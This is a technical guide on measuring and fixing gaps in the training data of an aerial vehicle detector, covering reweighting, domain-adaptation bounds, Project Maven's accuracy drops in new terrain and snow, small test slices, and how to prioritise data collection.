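The weights of all 10,000 images add up to 10,000. Their squares add up to 3,184 for day, 2,500 for dusk and 122,500 for night, or about 128,200 in total. The effective sample size is therefore

10,000² / 128,200 ≈ 780

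Night images account for nearly all of the loss. Adding 900 of them and recalculating the weights would raise the effective sample size to about 5,600. Adding 900 day images instead would hardly change it.

The same weights can correct a test result, with the same loss of precision. Applying them to the 2,000 held-out images, 20 of which were taken at night, gives an estimated miss rate of 17% for operation B. With one vehicle per image, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 9% to 25%.

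The method depends on two assumptions, which Breitholtz and Johansson (2023) describe in *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*. Covariate shift means that the same image would have the same label in training and in operation, and overlap means that everything that can occur in operation can also occur in training. Breitholtz and Johansson call both assumptions strong and note that no statistical test can verify covariate shift.

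Snow violates the overlap condition because it occurs in operation but not in the training data. Even a very large weight cannot correct this, because there are no snow images to apply it to, so the weighted data would still describe an operation without snow.

Weighting by light alone can also hide a missing combination of light and terrain. In operation B, if light and terrain are independent, 14% of flight time is at night over desert and 21% is at night over other terrain. The weight of 35 makes the 100 images of desert at night represent both. If the team weighted by light and terrain together, those images would have a weight of 14, and no images would represent the other 21%. A team that weights by light alone could see the right proportion of night images and conclude that it has covered night flying, when its images cover less than half of that flight time.

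### Reweighting in deep networks

Weights also affect deep networks less than the formula suggests. A large network can fit almost every training image, and once the loss on a night image is close to zero, 35 times that loss is still close to zero. In experiments published in 2019, Byrd and Lipton found that weights influenced deep networks early in training, but the effect faded as training continued. Some kinds of regularisation, which discourages a network from fitting its data too closely, restored part of the effect.

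The main alternative is resampling, in which the team repeats night images or leaves out day images until the proportions are right. Repeating images adds no new scenes, and leaving out day images discards information. Even so, Idrissi and colleagues reported in 2022 that subsampling or reweighting known groups matched more elaborate methods on common benchmarks for worst-group accuracy. They also found that knowing each image's group mattered more for choosing between trained models than for training them.

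These results fit the finding by Alloula and colleagues that balancing helps on some tasks and has no effect on others. Reweighting is easy to try, but the team needs separate night images to check whether it worked, preferably from operation B. Ben-David and colleagues prove that two tasks can look identical in the available data even though reweighting greatly improves the result on one and ruins it on the other. In their setting, the learner has labelled training data but only unlabelled data from operation, so it can't tell the two tasks apart, whereas labelled images from operation would distinguish them.

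### What the theory of domain adaptation guarantees

Domain adaptation is the study of models that learn from one distribution and work in another. Its best-known result comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. For a model h that makes yes-or-no decisions, let R(Q, h) be its error rate under training conditions and R(P, h) its error rate in operation. Then

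R(P, h) ≤ R(Q, h) + ½ d(P, Q) + λ

A model's error in operation is at most the sum of its error under training conditions, a measure of how much the two sets of conditions differ, and the error that even the best single model would make.

The divergence d depends on the kind of model. Two models of that kind may disagree with each other at different rates in operation and in training, and d is twice the largest difference between those rates that any pair can produce. So d is large if some pair agrees on the training data but disagrees in operation, like the two detectors that differed only over snow. A team can estimate d from unlabelled images. Doing so adds a term to the bound, but this term shrinks as the number of images grows.

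The term λ belongs to the model h* with the lowest combined error in both settings:

λ = R(Q, h*) + R(P, h*)

If the same dark shape is usually a truck in one region and usually a rock in the other, no single model does well in both, so λ is large and the bound guarantees little.

The proof has three steps:

1. In operation, h is wrong at most as often as h* is wrong plus as often as h and h* disagree.
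2. They disagree in operation at most ½ d more often than in training.
3. In training, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so at most R(Q, h) + R(Q, h*) of the time.

Adding these up gives the bound. For the drone, treat each vehicle as a yes-or-no decision and consider only light. The training and operational shares for B differ by a total variation distance of 0.40, which is the most that ½ d can be. Assume also that one detector could achieve an error of 3% in both settings, so that λ is 6%. The bounds are then

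- operation A: 4.5% + 1% + 6% = 11.5%
- operation B: 4.5% + 40% + 6% = 50.5%

The detector's actual miss rates are 4.2% in A and 17% in B. Both are within the bounds, as they must be, but the bound for B would be nearly the same for a detector that missed only 4% of vehicles in all lighting conditions. A high upper limit on the error gives no assurance that the error will be low, but it doesn't show that the error will be high.

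In practice, these bounds are often too loose to give any assurance. Breitholtz and Johansson surveyed 25 of them and found none that its original paper had computed in full. They then calculated four bounds for neural networks that recognised digits and classified X-rays. All four exceeded 100%, which made them useless because no error rate can be higher than that. Some became informative when the researchers used part of the data to set up the calculation in advance, and the best of those they could estimate used importance weighting. That bound again requires overlap, so it can't be used for snow.

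Without labels from operation, a team also can't estimate λ. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) calls the bound very conservative in many cases because of this term. It replaces λ with the difference between the correct labels in the two settings, which can tighten the bound but still requires knowledge about labels in operation.

The same caution applies to simpler measures of mismatch. *Contrast transfer functions help quantify neural network out-of-distribution generalization in HRTEM* (2025), a study of electron-microscope images, estimated the KL divergence between image datasets with a classifier that distinguished them. The paper warns that this distance is not calibrated to the resulting increase in a model's loss. Nguyen and colleagues likewise found that their alarm responded to how much a shift harmed the model's performance, not to the size of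 the shift. The drone team can use a KL divergence of 1.04 for lighting to decide where to look, but they can't convert it into a number of missed vehicles.

### Weather in simulated drone images

In a simulation, researchers can change the weather while controlling the rest of the scene. Ngu, Taparia and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Distribution Shift*, used a drone simulator to take aerial images of a simulated city. They made six training sets of 1,000 images each. Five had one dominant weather effect (snow, dust, falling maple leaves, rain or fog) with low levels of the others, and the sixth had no weather effects. They trained the same type of detector on each set to find pedestrians, vehicles, vegetation and construction.

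They tested each detector on 100 new images with the same weather as its training set, then on three sets of 1,000 images in which several effects could be strong at once. The table shows the F1 score, which combines the share of objects found with the share of detections that are correct. A perfect detector scores 1.

| Training weather | Same weather | Mixed weather, set 1 | Mixed weather, set 2 | Mixed weather, set 3 |
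|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.68 | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.41 |
| Snow | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.32 | 0.57 |
| Dust | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.32 | 0.52 |
| Maple leaves | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.32 | 0.57 |
| Rain | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.32 | 0.52 |
| Fog | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.31 | 0.48 |

Every detector did worse in mixed weather, which may be because none was trained on such mixtures, because several strong effects hide more of each object, or both. Ngu and colleagues had no detector trained on mixed weather for comparison, so they could not separate the two causes. In the second set, the five detectors trained with weather effects all scored 0.31 or 0.32, which suggests that much of the difficulty lay in the images.

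Comparing the detectors within each test set is more informative, because they were all tested on the same images. On matching weather, the detector trained without weather effects did about as well as the others. On mixed weather, it was clearly the worst, scoring roughly half as high as the others on the first two sets. A drone team whose images all show clear air is in a similar situation, and the ordinary test would not reveal the problem.

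The five other training sets contained low levels of every effect, whereas the clear set contained none. The result is consistent with the idea that training on a little of a condition is much better than training on none, but it does not prove this. Each of those five sets also had one strong effect, which alone might have taught the detectors to cope with poor visibility.

Distance from the test images was again an imperfect predictor of performance. Ngu and colleagues identify the fog images as particularly far from the test images by the Fréchet Inception Distance, yet the fog detector did far better than the clear-weather one on the first two test sets and somewhat better on the third.

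They also tried to repair the errors with rules learned from the training data, such as a rule that pedestrians and vehicles should not overlap. On the first mixed set, the rules raised the share of the clear-weather detector's detections that were correct from 35% to 62%. The share of objects it found fell slightly, from 27% to 25%, because such rules can only discard detections. Similar rules might reduce the drone's false alarms in unfamiliar weather, but they would not find the vehicles that its detector misses.

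### New places

Moving a model to a new place changes the background and often much else. Camera traps, which photograph passing animals from a fixed position, are a classic example because each camera records the same background repeatedly. In a widely cited 2018 Caltech study of 20 camera locations (Beery and colleagues), described by R&D World, models did extremely well at the locations where they had been trained and poorly at new ones. Testing on a random split of images from the same cameras would have missed the poor performance at new locations.

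The satellite detector trained on Southern California lost accuracy in Northern California in the same way, though much less. In medicine, R&D World cites a review of 86 deep-learning algorithms for radiology, 81% of which were less accurate on external data. The loss is common, but narrow training data are only one of several possible explanations, because hospitals differ in equipment, patients and labelling practice as well as in how often each condition occurs.

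Public collections of aerial and satellite images cover large parts of the world thinly. *There Is No Data Like More Data* (Schmitt, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2023) examined the locations of about 300 datasets. A quarter were global, 21% covered Europe, 18% North America, 5% Africa, 4% South America and 1% Australia. The paper raises the question of whether published results would hold in the neglected regions but does not test it. A drone team that starts from public data will probably have few images of some regions, and needs its own test to measure how much that matters there.

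### Project Maven in the jungle and the snow

The US military's Project Maven most closely resembles the drone example. The Pentagon started the project in 2017 to find objects in drone video, and much of its early footage came from the Middle East. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter and author of a 2026 book on the project, told The Wire China that algorithms that had become good enough in desert conditions fell to 30% accuracy or less in the Philippines. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of the book, puts the success rate at 70% in Afghanistan and 30% in the Philippines.

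Manson said that the objects changed as well as the jungle background, so the fall from 70% to 30% reflects both unfamiliar backgrounds and unfamiliar targets. The system also sometimes performed poorly in the regions where the military first used it. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) reports that more than half of Maven's detections were wrong during its early use in Somalia. Poor performance in a new region is therefore weak evidence of transfer failure unless the same version of the system performed better in the old region.

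In Ukraine in early 2022, the US military's detection algorithms had trouble with snow, Russian tanks and tanks with their turrets blown off. In the podcast *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson said that detection scores fell to between 10% and 30%. She said that US forces gathered more satellite images and had companies retrain the algorithms overnight, using pictures of the column of tanks on the way to Kyiv, and that the scores then began to recover.

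That recovery is the best evidence in the Maven accounts that narrow training data were a cause. If snow had made the tanks invisible, new training images would not have helped. But the new images included both snow and tanks, so the recovery doesn't show how much of the failure was due to a lack of snow in the original training data and how much to a lack of tanks.

*NYT* (York, 2024), a Kyiv Independent article that cites Bloomberg, gives a figure for snow alone. Soldiers identified a tank correctly 84% of the time and Maven about 60%, but Maven's rate fell to 30% in snow. The article gives no separate figure for soldiers in snow, so Maven's rate could have fallen because the images were hard for anyone. The training data would be the likelier cause if the soldiers' rate had stayed near 84%.

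These figures all come from Bloomberg or Manson's reporting, so they don't independently confirm one another. Outsiders can hardly check them because, as Kraus notes, Maven's budget is classified and the project is exempt from freedom-of-information requests. All the accounts lack the number of test images and an exact definition of success.

Other sources support the pattern but give no numbers. Soldiers interviewed for *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) had noticed an algorithm getting worse as the weather changed, though it still worked. They consulted the developers, who improved it for different kinds of weather. In 2018, C4ISRNET quoted a deputy chief of Maven as saying that staff had retrained the project's first algorithm six times in five days after sending it to Africa. He suggested that one reason for such retraining might be training data from another region.

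More varied training data does not fix every failure in the field. Manson told The Wire China that the US military began a large effort in 2023 to collect images of Chinese ships. The algorithms learned to recognise a Chinese destroyer, but their accuracy was disappointing despite an enormous amount of data. Some of them run on vessels with a single camera, where a drop of sea spray on the lens can interrupt tracking. A second camera may help those vessels more than additional images of ships would.

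## Testing whether a missing condition matters, and collecting data for it

In Operation B, the drone flies over snow, and over towns and scrub at night. The detector's training data contain none of these conditions, which is a reason to suspect that it will miss vehicles there, but not proof. Tests can show which of the missing conditions harm detection, and most tests cost far less than a data collection campaign.

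### Why a gap may do no harm

The sensor may barely respond to the factor. A thermal camera records heat instead of reflected light, so darkness affects its images much less than an ordinary camera's. If a team had only daytime thermal images, its lighting score would be low, but night might pose little risk. Dusk could still cause problems because vehicles and the ground can have similar temperatures around sunset.

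A model can also be insensitive to a factor that the sensor records. In *Guiding Data Collection via Factored Scaling Curves*, Zha, Badithela and colleagues (2025) varied the surroundings of a robot arm. Changing the background had a negligible effect in their real-world set-up, so they stopped collecting data for it. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (Liao, Cui and colleagues, 2026) reports that robot models in earlier benchmarks were more sensitive to camera viewpoint and starting positions than to lighting and background texture. The order of sensitivity may differ for a drone detector, but a diversity score can't reveal it because the score doesn't measure how the model reacts.

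The detector may also combine conditions that it learned separately. Its training images show deserts at night and towns by day, so it might cope with towns at night if what it learned about darkness applies to any terrain. But models can fail to separate two things that always occur together in training. Qi, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Up Strategically*, fine-tuned six robot models on instructions that paired each colour with one kind of object. They then asked for a blue cup when the table held only a blue star and a red cup. In such tests, all six models followed the colour more often than the kind of object. The drone's night images have a similar weakness because they all show desert.

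### How far pretraining protects a fine-tuned model

Most detectors start from a network pretrained on a large, general collection of images, which probably includes snow and towns at night. Developers then fine-tune the network for its task on a smaller, narrower dataset. The drone team might hope that the detector still benefits from the pretraining images of snow.

*Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (2024) gives the rule of thumb that pretraining can help a model extrapolate but doesn't correct biases in the fine-tuning data. Handling snow requires extrapolation, so pretraining may help there. But if every vehicle in scrub in the fine-tuning data is a truck, the detector can still learn to use scrub as a sign of trucks, whatever data it was pretrained on.

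*Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification* (2024) argues that a large pretraining dataset is not enough, even for extrapolation. Its benchmark measures a model's accuracy on several unusual datasets, fine-tunes the model on one of them, and measures its accuracy on the others again. The drone team can run the same comparison if the pretrained network already recognises vehicles. If the detector finds fewer vehicles in snow after fine-tuning, it has lost some of the robustness it had from pretraining.

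Yu, Lee and colleagues (2025) provide figures for this kind of comparison in *WaymoQA*. They fine-tuned a general vision-language model to answer questions about driving scenes. Bright daylight accounts for 58% of their dataset and dark night for 1.5%. They then altered the scenes behind about 1,000 test questions to simulate other conditions. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the model lost on safety-critical questions.

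| Simulated condition | Loss before fine-tuning | Loss after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Dusk or dawn | 2.7 | 7.5 |
| Fog | 0.0 | 7.8 |
| Night | 3.5 | 5.6 |
| Overcast | 3.5 | 6.2 |
| Rain | 5.9 | 3.9 |
| Snow | 4.6 | 7.3 |

The average loss rose from 3.4 to 6.4 points, so fine-tuning made the model more sensitive to most of these changes. It also raised accuracy on safety-critical image questions from 61% to 71%, so the fine-tuned model was probably still better in every condition. Likewise, a larger loss in snow after fine-tuning would not be a reason to return the drone to its original network.

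The robot experiments are less reassuring. Zha and colleagues fine-tuned a large pretrained model on three tasks and found that it remained vulnerable to visual changes. Extra demonstrations with varied visual conditions brought the largest gains in all three tasks.

Fine-tuning a model only on the missing condition can make it worse on conditions it was already trained on. *Domain-Incremental Semantic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving under Adverse Driving Conditions* (2025) reports that a detector fine-tuned first on day images and then on night images lost about 7.5 points on day images, measured by mean average precision, a standard detector score from 0 to 100. When the drone team adds night images, it should keep day images in the training data.

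### Simulated perturbations

The easiest test is to darken a few hundred of the team's existing labelled test images in steps and record the miss rate at each step. The labels stay valid because darkening the images doesn't move the vehicles.

NRTK's *Operational Risk Factors in Computer Vision* lists real-world conditions that can harm a vision system and the functions this open-source toolkit has for simulating them. The toolkit has no function for some conditions that matter to a drone, and it can simulate others only in part.

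| Condition in operation | Function in NRTK | What the simulation leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Night | Brightness | Headlights, street lamps, the disappearance of sun shadows |
| Snow or fog in the air | Haze | Snow on the ground and on vehicles |
| Vibration | Blur from jitter | Little, if the strength is realistic |
| A different viewing angle | None | |
| Clouds | None | |
| A camera's switch to a low-light mode | None | |

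A detector that misses many vehicles after slight darkening will probably have trouble at night too. Passing the test is weaker evidence that the detector will work at night, because a darkened noon image still has noon shadows. The haze function is a poor test for operation B, where the missing condition is snow on the ground.

Generative networks can change images more completely. *Data Shift of Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2025) used one to turn day scenes into night scenes, but the generated images contained artefacts that real night images lack. Such artefacts can lower a detector's score for reasons unrelated to night.

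The results of Yu and colleagues suggest that this happens. Overcast weather accounts for 27% of their dataset, so the fine-tuned model had trained on many examples of it. Yet on ordinary driving scenes, the model lost 9.2 points when the researchers made the sky overcast, more than in simulated fog (6.7) or snow (5.9). Some of that loss probably came from the alteration itself. The drone team can check for this by simulating a condition that is common in its training data, such as scrub by day. If the detector does worse on simulated scrub than on real scrub, the difference indicates how much the simulation itself lowers performance.

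### A small test slice

Testing on real images of the missing condition is more reliable. One or two weeks of trial flights, or footage from another unit with the same camera, can provide enough images for a test long before there are enough for training.

Missed vehicles deserve the most attention. *RT-SDGOD* (2026), a study of detectors in unfamiliar driving conditions, attributes most of their loss of performance to objects they fail to find. To count misses, the team has to know where the vehicles are. People who label dark images by eye may overlook the same vehicles the detector misses, which would make the miss rate look too low. Position records from the team's own vehicles avoid this problem.

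The number of vehicles in the slice limits what the team can conclude. If the detector finds all n vehicles, the 95% upper limit for its miss rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), the same formula as for flights that met no snow.

| Independent vehicles | Upper limit if the detector misses none | 95% interval if it misses 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 19% to 64% |
| 100 | 3% | 30% to 50% |
| 300 | 1% | 34% to 46% |

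A hundred vehicles are enough to establish that a 40% miss rate is a serious problem, but showing that a detector misses fewer than 1% takes about 300 vehicles without a single miss. For requirements in between, the team can calculate the sample size in advance. For example, if the customer accepts a miss rate of up to 30% and the true rate is 20%, a slice of about 120 vehicles has an 80% chance of showing that the detector meets the requirement.

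These numbers apply to independent trials, and frames from one flight are not independent. They may show the same truck on the same road under the same moon, so if the detector misses the truck in one frame, it will probably miss it in the next. If each flight contributes m images and the errors within a flight have a correlation of ρ, the effective number of images is roughly

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

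If 100 images come from five flights and images from the same flight have a correlation of 0.3, the effective sample size is 100 / 6.7, or about 15 independent images. The interval around a 40% miss rate then widens from 30–50% to about 16–68%. In the extreme case, 300 practically identical frames without a miss count as one successful trial, which only puts an upper limit of 95% on the miss rate. Twenty short flights therefore provide more information than one long flight with the same number of images.

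The team should also keep all frames from the same flight in either the training set or the test set. Otherwise the detector can do well on a test image because it trained on the preceding frame. Yu and colleagues split their driving data by scenario for this reason. DataEval recommends removing near-duplicates from video before any other analysis, partly to prevent such leaks.

A high miss rate in the slice doesn't show that the missing training data caused it, since any detector has more trouble finding vehicles in the dark. *Mitigating Illumination-Induced Domain Shift in Night-Time Pedestrian Detection for Intelligent Vehicles* (2026) separates the two causes. It tests a detector trained only on day images in both day and night conditions, and compares it with versions trained further on night images, including one that used the complete set of real ones. The improvement from real night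 images shows how much of the drop in performance at night more data can repair. The drone team can't make this comparison for snow until it has some snow images to train on.

A team that varies altitude and viewing angle as well as light and terrain could easily have a hundred combinations of conditions to test. Liao and colleagues propose choosing which to test one at a time. After some random trials, a statistical model predicts performance for every combination and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. The team then tests the combination whose result would be most informative and uses that result to update the predictions.

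The method was tested in 2,331 real trials of a robot arm on three tasks, with varying object position, table height and camera viewpoint. With a budget of 100 trials, it typically saved 20 to 40 trials compared with random choice. A team that uses it shouldn't simply average the results to estimate the overall miss rate, because the chosen trials are not a random sample of operations.

### Leaving out a condition that the team already has

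The team can also test how much a missing condition matters by removing one from its training data. It has 800 images of scrub, so it can train one detector with scrub and one without, then compare them on scrub images that neither has seen. Both training sets need to be the same size, or the detector trained without scrub could do worse because it had fewer images. The team should also train each version several times, because behaviour in an unfamiliar condition can depend on the network's random starting values.

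Suppose the detectors trained with and without scrub both miss 4% of vehicles over desert. Over scrub, the first misses 6% and the second 14%. The miss rate is then 2 points higher over scrub than over desert even when scrub is in the training data, and leaving scrub out raises it by another 8 points. If that second increase were small, it would show that the detector can handle at least one unfamiliar terrain. The detector might still miss more vehicles over snow, which looks less like desert than scrub does.

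Lanus and colleagues carried out a systematic version of this test in 2024 on RarePlanes, a collection of satellite images. The real images in *RarePlanes* (2020) have 14,707 labelled aircraft. Lanus and Freeman, in *Combinatorial Testing Applications for Artificial Intelligence Metacognition*, describe the procedure:

1. Build one test set that covers every combination of condition values under study.
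2. For each combination, build a training set that leaves it out.
3. Train a new model from scratch on each training set, keeping the size of the set, the network design and the training settings the same.
4. Divide the test set into images with the left-out combination and images without it, and compare the model's performance on the two parts.

The factors were biome (the type of natural environment), hour of day, image resolution, season and off-nadir angle (how far from straight down the satellite was pointed). In slides from May 2024, Lanus, Lee and Freeman used logistic regression on the results to test, for each factor, whether performance depended on the match between conditions in the test images and in training. The table gives the p-values for precision (the share of detections that are correct), recall (the share of aircraft found) and F1.

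| Factor | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biome | 0.0002 | 0.0007 | 0.0002 |
| Hour of day | 0.0029 | 0.0011 | 0.0012 |
| Resolution | 0.030 | 0.024 | 0.022 |
| Season | 0.15 | 0.038 | 0.063 |
| Off-nadir angle | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.37 |

A control analysis that included the conditions in training showed no significant effect on precision (p = 0.42), recall (p = 0.90) or F1 (p = 0.71). This suggests that the left-out conditions were not simply harder.

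A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the factor had no effect. The table contains 15 p-values, so one or two could fall below 0.05 or 0.1 by chance. A strict correction for 15 tests lowers the threshold from 0.05 to 0.0033. Biome and hour of day still pass on all three measures, while resolution and season do not.

A p-value depends on the number of test images as well as the size of the drop in performance, so the p-values don't rank the risks. If leaving out one condition raises the miss rate from 10% to 12%, and each rate comes from 5,000 vehicles, p is about 0.001. If leaving out another raises it from 10% to 30%, but each rate comes from only 20 vehicles, p is above 0.1. The second condition may be far more dangerous, although its p-value is about a hundred times as high. Neither the slides nor Lanus and Freeman's summary gives the size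 of any drop, so the results don't show whether leaving out a biome lowered F1 by one point or thirty.

The p-values may also be too low, because the regression appears to count every test item as an independent trial, even though items from the same satellite image share their biome, hour and season.

For the drone, the experiment is good evidence that a missing terrain or time of day can matter. We can conclude less from it about viewing angle, because a high p-value doesn't prove there is no effect, and a drone can look at a vehicle from much flatter angles than most satellites do. The models were also trained from scratch, and a pretrained detector might lose less performance, so the drone team should repeat the test with its own network.

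### Which conditions to collect first

The density ratio for snow in operation B is infinite, which seems to put snow at the top of the list. Test results can change that order. The benefit of collecting data for condition c is approximately

P(c) k(c) [e_now(c) − e_later(c)]

where P(c) and k(c) are again the operational share and the cost of a miss, and the bracket is the expected fall in the miss rate. The next table assumes that all misses are equally costly and that light and terrain are independent. Its miss rates are illustrative.

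| Condition in B | Share of flight time | Miss rate now | Expected later | Fall in overall miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Night over desert | 14% | 40% | 20% | 2.8 points |
| Night over scrub | 10.5% | 45% | 20% | 2.6 points |
| Night over towns | 7% | 55% | 25% | 2.1 points |
| Night over snow | 3.5% | 45% | 25% | 0.7 points |
| Snow by day or dusk | 6.5% | 12% | 6% | 0.4 points |

Here, night over desert ranks first, even though the team already has 100 images of it, and snow by day or dusk ranks last, even though the training data contain no snow. If permits for towns are expensive, dividing each benefit by the price of the flights would favour the desert further. The order changes if the customer requires a detection rate of at least 70% everywhere, because towns at night are then furthest from meeting the requirement.

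Collecting data for one condition can also improve the detector's performance in another. Images from night flights over scrub may improve detection over towns at night, so the team should test all the slices again after each campaign. Before paying for any flights, the team should also check whether another available model already covers the condition. Lanus, Lee and Freeman list this option for a customer whose model was trained on desert data but whose mission is in the Arctic.

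Within a condition, variety matters more than the number of frames. *RoboPocket* (2026) cites a study of robot learning in which adding environments and objects improved performance in new places much more than adding demonstrations in the same scene. For the drone, this suggests collecting data over new towns and on new nights rather than making longer flights above the same street.

Labelling is a separate expense from collection. DataEval can rank unlabelled images by how little they resemble the labelled ones, so the team can label the most novel first. In DataEval's own tests of choosing subsets, a mixture of typical and unusual images gave the most consistent improvement. The retraining experiments with rotated digits also favoured a mixture.

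### How many images, and when to stop

A learning curve shows how the error falls as the number of images grows. DataEval fits the curve

f(n) = c n⁻ᵐ + c₀

where m determines how fast the error falls and c₀ is the error that remains however many images the team adds. Suppose the team trains detectors with 25, 50, 75 and 100 of its night images, and they miss 70%, 52%, 45% and 40% of vehicles at night. A curve with c = 3, m = 0.5 and c₀ = 0.10 fits these results. It predicts a miss rate of 30% with 225 night images, 20% with 900 and 15% with 3,600. It never reaches 10%, and for such a target DataEval's software returns −1 instead of a number of images.

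Four early results aren't enough to establish that limit. A curve without the last term, f(n) = 2.57 n⁻⁰·⁴⁰, fits them almost equally well and reaches 10% with about 3,100 images. The two curves differ by only two points at 400 images but by more than four at 1,600, and a test with 400 independent vehicles could just detect that larger difference. The team should therefore collect images in stages and refit the curve after each one, rather than order 3,000 images based on the first 100.

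Collection can stop when the detector meets the requirement on the slice, allowing for the confidence interval. It should also stop when the next batch would cost more than the expected improvement is worth. If performance levels off before meeting the requirement, more images of the same kind won't help, and the team needs a different sensor, a different model or a less demanding task. The final test needs vehicles and flights that weren't used to make these decisions, because a team that repeatedly picks the best result on one slice will overestimate its detector's performance.

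### Scaling curves for separate factors

Zha and colleagues developed a method for dividing a budget between several factors. They worked with robot policies, which are networks that turn camera images into movements and learn from demonstrations by a human operator. Their dataset has some demonstrations under standard conditions and others in which one factor, such as lighting or table height, varies. The method has four steps:

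1. Remove the demonstrations for one factor, then put them back in stages and train a policy at each stage.
2. Measure each policy's success in the target conditions, in which several factors may change at once.
3. Fit a power law to the results, for which about four stages are often enough, and extend it to the size of the planned collection.
4. Repeat this for the other factors, and collect data for the one with the steepest predicted improvement.

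Drawing the curves requires no new training data. To save effort, the researchers usually removed factors in pairs, which required 12 policies for five factors.

They compared the method with collecting equal amounts of data for all factors and with collecting data only for the factor where the policy did worst. They also tried Re-Mix, an existing method for weighting parts of a dataset. The table shows average success rates over five simulated tasks.

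| Strategy | 20 extra demonstrations | 100 extra demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Steepest curve | 54.9% | 66.9% |
| Worst factor | 50.8% | 58.5% |
| Equal shares | 48.1% | 55.4% |
| Re-Mix | 45.0% | 47.2% |

The second row matters for the drone team because the slice with the most misses is not always the one where new images help most. Concentrating on one pair of factors isn't always best either. In a simulated pick-and-place task where the curves were about equally steep, spreading 100 demonstrations over all factors gave a success rate of 70%, compared with 62% for using only the pair with the steepest curve. In another task, where one pair's curve was clearly steeper, concentrating on that pair gave 84%, compared with 50% for spreading. Zha and colleagues therefore recommend spreading data collection over all factors when the curves are similar and concentrating it on one pair when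 that pair's curve is clearly steeper.

On real robots, the method beat the alternatives by up to 26 percentage points, but each policy had only about 15 trials. With 10 successes in 15 trials, the 95% interval for the success rate runs from about 38% to 88%. The simulated results are much more precise because they use roughly 4,000 trials per policy. The power law also assumes that success approaches 100% with enough data, so it can't be used to detect a limit below 100%, like the c₀ in DataEval's curve.

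A variant that takes less work skips the trials and measures how closely the policy's embeddings of target scenes match those of its training scenes. It did about as well as the full method in the reported tests. The drone team could use it with unlabelled images from trial flights, after checking on night images that the measure correlates with the actual miss rate.

Two papers from 2026 try to reduce the effort further. Qi and colleagues used a single ranking of the factors that the robot models they had tested tended to neglect, and collected more data for those factors. When all five factors varied, 400 demonstrations collected this way gave better results than 800 collected with the other strategies. In one case, the method did worse than random collection, reaching 51% compared with 68%.

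*GUILD* (Dass, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) needs only one training run per round instead of several for each factor. It uses that run to estimate how the error on a small set of target demonstrations would change if each training demonstration counted slightly more or less. Each round adds a small batch of data for the task with the most useful demonstrations, and the next round estimates again because the benefit of a task shrinks as its data accumulate. In simulation, this method matched or beat scaling curves on three tasks. It also beat the average of eight roboticists who planned the collection themselves, which is a reason to test a team's intuition before paying for flights.

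None of these experiments used an aerial detector, so they support the procedure more than any particular order of factors. The drone team also doesn't yet have the snow data it would need to run them. A scaling curve needs snow images to remove and put back, and the method of Dass and colleagues needs labelled examples from the target conditions. The team would first have to make a few short flights over snow, on different days and over different ground.

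## When the missing data cannot be collected: limits on use and documentation

Suppose the drone team collects what it can for operation B. It adds 1,000 night images over desert and 1,000 over scrub, which brings the dataset to 12,000 images and lowers the miss rate at night over both terrains to 20%. The diversity scores rise to 0.26 for lighting and 0.20 for terrain, so DataEval still flags both factors. The team cannot collect night images over towns, because the authorities have refused it a permit for those flights, or images of snow, because the customer needs the detector in October, before the first snow.

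The last part of DataEval's rule now applies, so the team has to document the gap and limit the detector's use accordingly. It should first check that the data really cannot be collected.

### Impossible or only inconvenient

*SimD3* (2026), a paper on detecting drones, lists the usual obstacles to collecting such images: time, expense, weather, restricted airspace, safety regulations and limited access to controlled flights. *Synthetic-to-Real Pipeline for Safe Landing Zone Detection* (2026) adds labelling, which can take two hours for one image if every pixel needs a label. The drone team's labelling is much faster because they only have to draw boxes around vehicles. Most of these obstacles have a workaround worth trying first.

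| Obstacle | Example for the drone | Possible way round |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Only the customer may fly in the region | Ask the customer for footage |
| Danger | Icing could bring the drone down | Mount the same camera on a mast or a larger aircraft |
| Rarity | Snow covers the desert once in several years | Search archives, or fly over snow elsewhere |
| Time | No snow falls before October | Deliver the detector now and add snow in spring |
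| Law | No permit for night flights over towns | Use a military training village, or another country |
| Cost | A winter campaign exceeds the budget | Collect a small batch and measure the improvement |

Evidence helps to distinguish data that cannot be collected from data that is only inconvenient to collect. A refused permit has a date and a signature, but people often say "we would never get permission" when nobody has asked. If the obstacle is cost, the team should write "too expensive" and give the price, because the next customer may have more money, or lose more from each missed vehicle, and so may decide the data is worth collecting.

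Data missing from a place where the drone will fly can usually be collected once the system enters service, so the gap can have an end date. The refused permit covers only the developer's test flights. Once operation B begins, the customer's missions will take the drone and its camera over those towns at night. During the first missions, a crew member can do the searching while the drone records video, which the team then labels for the next version of the detector.

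### Synthetic images as a partial substitute

A simulator can produce snowy images at any time of year and label every vehicle automatically. *RarePlanes* tested how far such images can replace real ones. It added 50,000 synthetic images to its real satellite images, dividing the synthetic ones evenly between five biomes and four kinds of weather, including snow. It trained a detector on different training sets and tested it on real images. The table gives the detector's mean average precision, first averaged over strict and lenient requirements for how well a box must fit, then for the lenient requirement alone.

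| Training data | Average | Lenient fit |
|---|---|---|
| Real images | 73.3 | 96.8 |
| Synthetic images | 54.9 | 87.0 |
| Synthetic images, then about 10% of the real ones | 69.2 | 95.3 |

The detector trained only on synthetic images found most of the aircraft but placed its boxes less exactly. It did much worse when it also had to classify the aircraft by role, scoring 35.9, compared with 68.2 for the detector trained on real images. We can't tell how much the synthetic images contributed to the third row's result, which looks good for so few real images, because the experiment had no detector trained on that 10% of real images alone.

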